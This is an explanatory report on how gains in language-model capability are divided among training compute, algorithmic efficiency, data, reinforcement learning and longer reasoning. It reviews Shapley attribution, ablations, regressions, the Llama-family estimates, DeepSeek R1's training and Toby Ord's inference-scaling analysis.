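A method with an algorithmic efficiency of 2 needs half as much training compute as the reference method to reach the same performance. If a developer uses five times the compute and a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute, which is the product of compute and efficiency, rises tenfold. On a logarithmic scale the two contributions add, so compute accounts for 70% of the gain (ln 5 ÷ ln 10) and algorithms for 30%.

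Researchers can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of text it was trained on. They cannot observe algorithmic efficiency, so they infer it from the part of the gain that compute doesn't explain, and any error in the compute estimate also distorts the estimate for algorithms. Suppose a new model performs as if effective compute had risen tenfold, but outsiders know only that its training compute rose by somewhere between two and six times. Compute's share of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, could then be from 30% to 78%. The remainder also includes better training data, which is why *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls its usual name, "algorithmic progress", misleading.

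Compute-equivalent gain applies the same idea to a single improvement. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement's benefit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f(C) such that the old method with compute C performs as well as the new method with compute C ÷ f(C). If f(C) is constant, the improvement's contribution doesn't depend on how much compute the developer used. If f(C) rises with C, the contribution grows with compute, so the benefits of the two can't be cleanly separated.

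### Why the shares depend on the order

Suppose a developer could train all four combinations of two changes, with these gains on a capability index:

| Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Old amount | Old amount | 0 |
| More | Old amount | 4 |
| Old amount | More | 3 |
| More | More | 12 |

If the developer adds pre-training first, it contributes 4 of the 12 points and reinforcement learning contributes the other 8. In the opposite order, reinforcement learning contributes 3 points and pre-training contributes 9. Both accounts are correct, because 5 of the points appear only when the developer makes both changes, and the data give no basis for assigning those points to either one.

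The usual compromise is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members. It averages each cause's contribution over all orders of adding the causes. Pre-training gets (4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5 points and reinforcement learning gets (3 + 8) ÷ 2 = 5.5. The shares add up to the whole gain, and the rule doesn't favour either cause.

The Shapley value is a convention for sharing credit, and it does not predict what would happen without one of the causes. Leaving out the extra pre-training would reduce this developer's gain by 9 points, not 6.5. The shares also depend on how finely the causes are divided. Suppose the extra reinforcement learning consists of new practice problems and the compute to train on them, and neither helps without the other. Counting them as two causes lowers pre-training's share from 6.5 points to 5.7 and raises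 the combined share of reinforcement learning to 6.3, even though the models have not changed. The calculation also needs a score for every combination of causes, so two causes require four models and five require 32.

### Ablation, matched pairs and regression

Ablation is the most direct way to get some of those scores. Researchers remove one change from the training recipe, retrain the model and measure how much worse it does. Everything else stays the same, so the difference is the causal effect of that change. But retraining is expensive, so most published ablations use small models. Ablations also measure what each change adds to a recipe that already contains the others. In the example, the two ablations would show losses of 9 and 8 points, which add up to 17 even though the total gain is only 12.

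A cheaper method is to compare existing models that differ in only one respect, such as versions of the DeepSeek and Qwen models with and without additional reinforcement learning. How much such a pair can establish depends on how closely it is matched, which only the developer knows for certain. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) created their own matched pairs by training each of several model designs, from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, on each of several datasets from 2019 to 2025. This fills in the kind of table shown above. They say that a naive reading of their result would credit most progress from 2019 to 2024 to better data. One reason for caution is that the experiment measures the split between data and model design only at the scale the researchers could afford, and the split may differ at the frontier.

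Regression can estimate the contribution of each cause without training any new models. Researchers collect the scores, release dates and training compute of many existing models, then estimate how scores vary with compute among models released at the same time, and with release date among models trained with the same compute. This method can include models that no outsider could retrain. Its weakness is that developers choose their compute and data, often after small experiments have shown them how good their methods are, so the effects of compute, data and methods are hard to separate.

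*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that regressions can misestimate algorithmic progress when the quality of developers' methods is correlated with the size of their datasets. Suppose a developer with excellent methods needs only a modest dataset to build a leading model, while a rival with poorer methods needs an enormous one to reach about the same score. Data then appears to have little effect, so the regression attributes too much of the improvement over the years to algorithms. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, it attributes too little. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the regression estimate was 93% when the correlation was −0.5 and 16.5% when it was 0.5.

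Developers could avoid most of these problems, because they know their compute and can run ablations at scale. Their public statements are usually much less specific. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as guessing in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Amodei is better placed to know than any outsider, but nobody outside Anthropic can check his guess.

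### The 2024 estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known early estimate by regression. Anson Ho also led the later Rosetta Stone paper behind the ECI, but the 2024 study measured something simpler than general capability. It used about 230 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. The researchers started from an established formula for a model's prediction error:

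L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then multiplied N and D by factors that grow by a fixed percentage each year. The fitted growth rates measure how much faster error fell than it would have from larger models and datasets alone. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two rates gives a growth rate for effective compute.

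"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this algorithmic progress was equivalent to using about 22,000 times more compute. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. A Shapley analysis of the fall in prediction error attributed a larger share to compute, between 60% and 95%, and the rest to algorithms. The range is wide partly because the share depends on which models are compared. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for example, larger models and datasets account for 93% of the fall.

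Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold figure. They had never observed a saving that large, because nobody had trained an old design with enough compute to make the comparison. New methods and larger budgets had also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data, and it leaves out post-training. Most importantly for capability jumps, they say that it gives no reliable information about short periods or particular innovations, so although it can describe progress over a decade, it cannot explain why one release outperformed the last.

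Whitfill's criticism applies to this study in particular. The regression estimated β, the exponent for data, at about 0.04, while controlled experiments had found about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress in using data is divided by this exponent, so it could be roughly nine times too high. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents may differ for other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data. But such a large gap is a good reason to prefer experiments where they exist.

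### Improvements that are worth more in larger models

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in the laboratory. They took a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components turned out to matter little:

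| Component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Where the network rescales its internal values | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters (AdamW instead of plain gradient descent) | 1.67 |
| Way of representing word order | 1.44 |
| Activation function, which transforms values inside the network | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05 |

They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement in efficiency, but the modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't fit it. Ablations can therefore overstate the combined effect of many small improvements.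 Even after adding generous estimates from other papers for better data and other techniques, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

The rest appeared when they trained both designs at several sizes. As compute C increases, the transformer's error above the unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^−0.093, and the LSTM's in proportion to C^−0.067. Setting the two errors equal shows that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about C^0.28. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. The fitted curves give approximately these values:

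| Compute used to train the LSTM | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 26 |
| 10²⁰ operations | 94 |
| 10²² operations | 340 |

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also mattered more at large scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any additional compute to train a larger model. Two years later, a team at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in a small model but a great deal in a very large one.

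For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain to the Chinchilla correction. Everything else they counted contributes 2.6-fold, including mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. For those designs, they relied on other papers. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data may explain some of the difference.

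The qualitative finding is more certain than the total. The experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by a factor of about 100,000. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction but kept the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though the transformer and the Chinchilla correction still made up most of it. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as thoroughly as they have tuned transformers. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support. In its small-scale tests, the advances that the team expected to depend on compute did nothing or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at every scale.

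The same curves show that the problem of order matters in practice. Moving from an LSTM trained on 10¹⁶ operations to a transformer trained on 10²² changes both compute and architecture. Measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each result, extra compute alone gives a gain of 10⁶, the transformer alone about 10^1.2, and both together about 10^9.5. Compute's share of the logarithmic gain is 63% if compute is added first and 88% if the transformer is added first. The Shapley average is 75%. Two people who disagree about whether compute caused "two thirds" or "nearly nine tenths" of such a gain could therefore differ only in the order in which they added the causes.

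The measured gain depends just as much on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing compute. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this could mislead a forecaster, because one old invention that yields larger gains as compute grows can look like a steady supply of new inventions. This matters for predictions of what software progress could do if compute stopped growing.

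### The search for a "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated improvements that spread through the whole industry from advantages that belong to one company. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Their regression was

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

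Here y is the score after a correction for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would take a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures lasting differences between companies, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute.

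Shared progress raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 between the earliest and latest periods. The factor was already about 7.8 in the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. Differences between companies were larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and the most efficient company used it about 61 times as efficiently as they did. Even within the same company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. These factors don't measure algorithms alone, because "efficiency" here includes good datasets, fine-tuning for particular skills and help from stronger teacher models.

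At the frontier, compute outweighed everything else. The best model in the earliest period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and the best in the latest was GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. The researchers estimate that training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two. In log-odds, the gain breaks down as follows, with a small discrepancy from rounding:

| Cause | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
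| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between developers | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute explains more than the whole gain because GPT-4.5 did worse than the regression predicts for a model of its size and developer. This shortfall may be real, or it may come from an overestimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. OpenAI has not published that number, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true amount were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the shortfall specific to the models would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. When they repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose data came from that website, compute was still the main cause of frontier progress. This supports the ranking of the causes but does not confirm the figure of 5,000.

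Below the frontier, by contrast, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold among major developers. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to this drop. A company can thus have a large secret advantage in making small models with little compute without leading the field in capability.

The study cannot explain the acceleration that began in 2024, because its main analysis leaves out reasoning models. The study had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When the analysis included the ten omitted reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

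### Estimates from the Llama families

The Rosetta Stone paper measured algorithmic progress with the same capability scores that underlie the ECI. Ho and colleagues first needed to know how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. Meta released each generation of its Llama models in several sizes, trained with essentially the same methods and data, so each generation is a set of matched models. Within a family, the researchers fitted

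capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k shows how much additional compute helps, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). The three families gave quite different answers:

| Family | Slope k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
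| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The average slope of 0.168 gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year. Because the slope, k, divides the exponent, a modest error in it changes the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues could not explain Llama 3.1's low slope and trusted it less than the others, but had no good reason to exclude it.

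Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 2.7-fold to ninefold. The estimate was fivefold when the analysis included models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, and ninefold when it followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest capability. Estimating the slope from all models at once gave 2.7-fold for the capability frontier and 3.5-fold for the best methods. These last two figures are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimated slope for compute includes some of the benefit of better methods.

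These results also give a rough split of frontier progress. At fixed compute, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the frontier as a whole rose by 0.55. Methods therefore account for slightly more than half of the gain. But the figure of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so their share could be anywhere from just under a fifth to about nine tenths.

The slope also determines how much extra compute would produce the same gain as a particular jump. On the public ECI scale, ten times the compute adds about 9 points at the average Llama slope. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value from Epoch AI's work that implies about 15 points. o1 scored 8.4 points above the earlier trend. Matching that lead with pre-training alone would have required about eight times the compute on the Llama slope,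 but less than four times on the steeper one.

### Why the estimates disagree

Converted to annual rates, the main results are as follows:

| Source | What the estimate compares | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction error of many models | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained small models, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues | Test scores, shared progress only | About 3.5-fold |
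| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone paper | Capability scores at the frontier | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

The highest and lowest published rates lie well outside this table. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, found only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stayed the same. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* asks how quickly the cheapest model to reach an existing level of capability gets cheaper. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.)

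Much of the gap between 1.6 and 60 comes from what each researcher counts as progress. Holding the data fixed removes what may be the largest source of improvement. The catch-up measure counts every source, including training on a stronger model's outputs, which can make a small model look far more efficient than expected from its own compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger public model to learn from, so the catch-up rate would greatly overstate how far improved methods advance the frontier. The rate is still useful for predicting how soon a capability will become cheap.

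Progress also differs between subjects. Mertens and colleagues found a factor of 11 for shared progress on a mathematics test, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that good post-training can achieve for a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. If better methods had steadily improved every skill, the other limits should have risen too. This pattern fits the earlier evidence that the acceleration was strongest where programs can check the answers.

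Similar estimates can also measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that all imply the compute needed halves every six to eight months. One comes from the 2024 study of prediction error, one is Amodei's guess, and one comes from the falling price of running open models. Efficiency in training and efficiency in use need not improve together, so the agreement among the three estimates does little to confirm any of them.

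The shares also vary with how much compute grew in the period studied. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute because they compare levels of performance, and the largest models use enormous amounts of compute. The Llama method compares yearly rates and puts compute's share slightly below half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adopts an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, but allows for a range of 31% to 71%. For pre-training up to about 2023, it is fairly safe to say that compute contributed more than algorithms. For all frontier progress since then, a roughly even split is a reasonable central guess, and the evidence does not justify a more exact one.

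### What outsiders cannot test

Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of training compute have been uncertain for models released since 2024, the period when the change of pace needs explaining. Even with accurate totals, outsiders could not separate the effects of pre-training and reinforcement learning without knowing how much compute each stage used. To separate either from the effects of data, they would also need to know what the model was trained on. The Rosetta Stone paper mentions that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on outputs from GPT-4.5. If so, some of GPT-4.5's compute contributed to o3 without appearing in any estimate of o3's compute.

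The final training run also uses only a small part of a developer's research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it used 10% of OpenAI's in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training. Finding a better method therefore takes compute too, because it requires experiments. Someone who divides a gain between "compute" and "algorithms" by looking only at the final run will credit algorithms with the benefit of the compute used in those experiments. There is no public data on how much compute AI agents use when they help with research.

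Even complete figures for every released model would not show how unreleased combinations of pre-training and post-training perform. Only the developer can train the same pre-trained model again with less reinforcement learning, or apply the new post-training to an older model. Developers probably already run smaller versions of these tests to decide how to allocate their compute. A published table of four scores for each major release, as in the example of 4, 3 and 12 points, would reveal more about the causes of a gain than another regression on public data.

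Cunningham and colleagues suggest similar comparisons for research itself. A company could randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra compute, then compare their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster research would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

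## How much comes from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published more than most developers about what reasoning training adds to a model. In January 2025 it released the reasoning model R1, less than a month after V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same pre-trained network. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) also describes R1-Zero, an experimental version trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks directly after pre-training.

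### How the training works, and why answers get longer

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic. The model wrote 16 answers to every question, and a program scored them. An answer earned a reward if its final result was correct or its code passed the tests, and another for marking off its reasoning in the required format. The training software then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

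advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the network to make the correct answers slightly more likely and the wrong ones slightly less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some, but not all, of the time.

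R1-Zero trained for 10,400 reinforcement learning steps and generated about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The model's answers also became much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Checking a result or trying a second approach takes more text and probably makes a correct answer more likely, so rewarding correct answers also encourages longer ones. At first DeepSeek limited answers to 32,768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When it doubled the limit at training step 8,200, both accuracy and average length jumped.

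The model writes long answers both during training and when people use it, so training compute and inference compute rise together. Developers can limit this to some extent by penalising long reasoning. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, under such a penalty, the model first improved on some tests, including AIME, by reasoning for longer, then came to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved again by lengthening its answers.

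### Matched pairs with and without reasoning training

Two pairs of models in Epoch AI's table come close to a controlled comparison of reasoning training: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and the July 2025 Instruct and Thinking versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In each pair, the gain from reasoning training was roughly equal to a year of progress at the old rate of about 6.4 ECI points a year.

| Pair | ECI scores | Gain in points | Gain in years | Approximate 90% range |
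|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.1 and 139.7 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 years |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 and 144.8 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.6 years |

Epoch's 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair. They are 128.6 to 135.6 for V3 and 137.3 to 140.8 for R1, and 135.4 to 141.0 and 142.7 to 147.6 for the two Qwen models. The ranges in the table are calculated as if the two errors in each pair were independent. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the true ranges are narrower.

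Neither pair isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before the first round of reinforcement learning, and later added about 800,000 more examples and a second round that also rewarded helpfulness. These extra stages made little difference on AIME, where R1-Zero scored 77.9% and R1 scored 79.8%. They contributed a good deal on broader tests such as MMLU-Pro, where R1-Zero scored 68.9% and R1 scored 84.0%.

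The Qwen models came out on the same day and have the same stated size. They could still differ in their post-training examples, and the Instruct version may also have had some reinforcement learning.

A third pair of models shows a much smaller gain. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 136.2 in January 2025, only one point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024. The uncertainty intervals on the two scores are about 8 and 13 points wide, so the true gain could be several points, but not every developer gets a six-point gain.

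DeepSeek achieved the gain with little extra compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 graphics processor (GPU) hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. R1's full recipe used more. But matching R1's gain through pre-training alone would have taken about three to five times the training compute, based on the two slopes used earlier of 9 and 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase.

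### Separating better reasoning from longer reasoning

Although the training is cheap, long answers cost money every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) estimated how much of the gain would remain if answer length were held fixed. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point.

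Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores at several answer lengths, and the scores fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. He used that line to estimate what the model would score with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between this estimate and the older model's score is the benefit of training at a fixed answer length. The rest of the gain comes from using longer answers, which were up to 30 times as long.

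| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Researchers at Epoch had earlier attributed about half of the gain to reinforcement learning and half to longer reasoning, based on tests of the reasoning model with its reasoning switched off. Ord points out that even then its answers were about twice as long as the older model's, so this comparison overstated the effect of the training. His own estimate comes from one pair of models and assumes a straight-line trend, which can't hold for scores near 0% or 100%. He also tried S-shaped curves for the mock AIME test and still found that longer answers contributed much more than the training did.

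The shares in the table also depend on the order in which Ord adds the causes. The older model needed the training because it could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens. If it would have gained nothing from them on MATH Level 5, then adding the tokens first credits all 34 points to the training, and averaging over both orders (the Shapley value) credits 20 points to the training and 14 to the tokens. Ord's result is best read as showing that most of the improvement requires the extra computation used to generate long answers.

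Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later chart, from the launch of o3, reinforcement learning compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between the early part of o1's training and the end of o3's, and the score on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

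OpenAI left the compute figures off the axes of the o1 charts. If o3's answers lengthened during training, as R1-Zero's did, the rise to 88% also includes some benefit from longer reasoning.

The return on the 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute is less unusual than it looks. In log-odds, the rise from 26% to 88% on AIME is about 0.76 for each tenfold increase, close to the 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found for total training compute on MMLU-Pro. The comparison favors reinforcement learning, because developers aim it at problems like those in AIME. Even so, the main difference between the two is that reinforcement learning started from so little compute that developers could increase it tenfold several times.

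Smooth curves on a logarithmic scale are also weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that brute force can produce similar curves, so OpenAI's charts do not show how much o1 improves on brute force.

Ord's percentages would need adjustment before being applied to longer tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model needs more tokens for a bigger job, just as a person needs more hours. On this view, only a rise in the model's cost relative to a person's counts as inference scaling. The objection applies to time horizons, where a model may cost more to run because it is completing longer tasks, but not to Ord's figures, because his three tests keep the questions fixed.

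### Whether the returns run out

Ord's straight lines cannot continue for ever, and Khatri and colleagues tried to find out where they bend. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted this curve to each training run:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. With B = 2, using three times M achieves 90% of the gain, and tripling the compute again raises that only to about 99%.

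In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first half closely matched the second half. But the curve's ceiling depended on developers' choices. More precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Allowing longer answers slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer whose returns are diminishing can therefore make further gains by switching to a better method or a bigger model.

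Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the bend is hard to see in advance. A straight line and an S-shaped curve usually fitted the first 200 steps of their two runs about equally well. When they nearly doubled the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

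The returns to reinforcement learning also depend on pre-training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games, then on examples of reasoning about positions, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with more pre-training started higher and improved faster during reinforcement learning. For one small model, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning grew from 5% to 32% as the total budget increased. The same link between pre-training and later gains appeared in mathematics, in a language model with a billion parameters. Some of the benefit of better pre-training therefore appears only during reinforcement learning, and researchers who ablated either stage would attribute that benefit to the stage they removed.

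### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already produces, so it might not add any abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

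Suppose the base model solves each problem 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves four fifths of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the others.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 128 | 92% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in several families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the Minerva test, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version after 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses did not explain the result, since 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that one base model solved had at least one answer with valid reasoning. They concluded that the training they studied made existing lines of reasoning more likely but did not create new ones.

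Perhaps those models had too little training. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Meta also found that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose steadily along with its pass@1. This is weaker evidence, because Meta measured pass@16 on training problems, and the reversals that Yue and colleagues found often appeared only with tens or hundreds of attempts.

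The newest experiments support both sides. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, training raised the success rate on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, first-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the effect on one programming test.

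Cheng and colleagues also found that the model used fewer different approaches per question after training, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2. Yet 12.7% of its answers took an approach that had not appeared in any of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Training may have taught the model new approaches, but 16 attempts is a small sample. An approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44% of cases. They also proved, in a simplified model, that training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

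The effect of reinforcement learning is easier to see in chess, where researchers can measure the probability of every move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could raise the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, though it also reinforced some wrong ones. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns more generally that success over many attempts is an imperfect measure of what a base model can solve by reasoning.

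The evidence mostly favours Yue and colleagues on short problems, but their distinction between making existing abilities more reliable and adding new ones does not hold for long tasks. If training raises the success rate on each step of a ten-step task from 10% to 90%, the chance of completing the task rises from one in ten billion to about 35%. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, yet in practice nobody could have found a successful attempt by sampling the base model.

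### Did it cause the 2024 break?

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning caused the initial step up at the break, and weaker evidence that they caused the steeper slope that followed. No other single change is as well supported. The timing fits, since OpenAI released the first two reasoning models in September 2024. The size of the step also fits, since reasoning training added about six points in the DeepSeek and Qwen pairs and Epoch's reasoning trend began 4.7 points above the older one.

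The pattern across subjects is also consistent with reinforcement learning as a cause. Epoch AI found the acceleration in measures that rely heavily on mathematics and programming, but not in WeirdML. R1's gains over V3 were similarly uneven. Guo and colleagues report no large improvement in software engineering, where DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning because the tests took too long to run.

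The steeper slope is harder to explain this way. Epoch's earlier analysis dated the change to April 2024, before the first reasoning models, though that date is probably too early. The bigger problem is that models without long reasoning were also improving quickly. Nine models in Epoch's non-reasoning series held the record between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. A least-squares line through their scores rises by 10.8 points a year, and every score is within a point of it. The slower rate of 6.4 points a year comes from including GPT-4, which came out a year before Claude 3 Opus and scored almost as well.

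The choice between these two lines changes the account of what happened.

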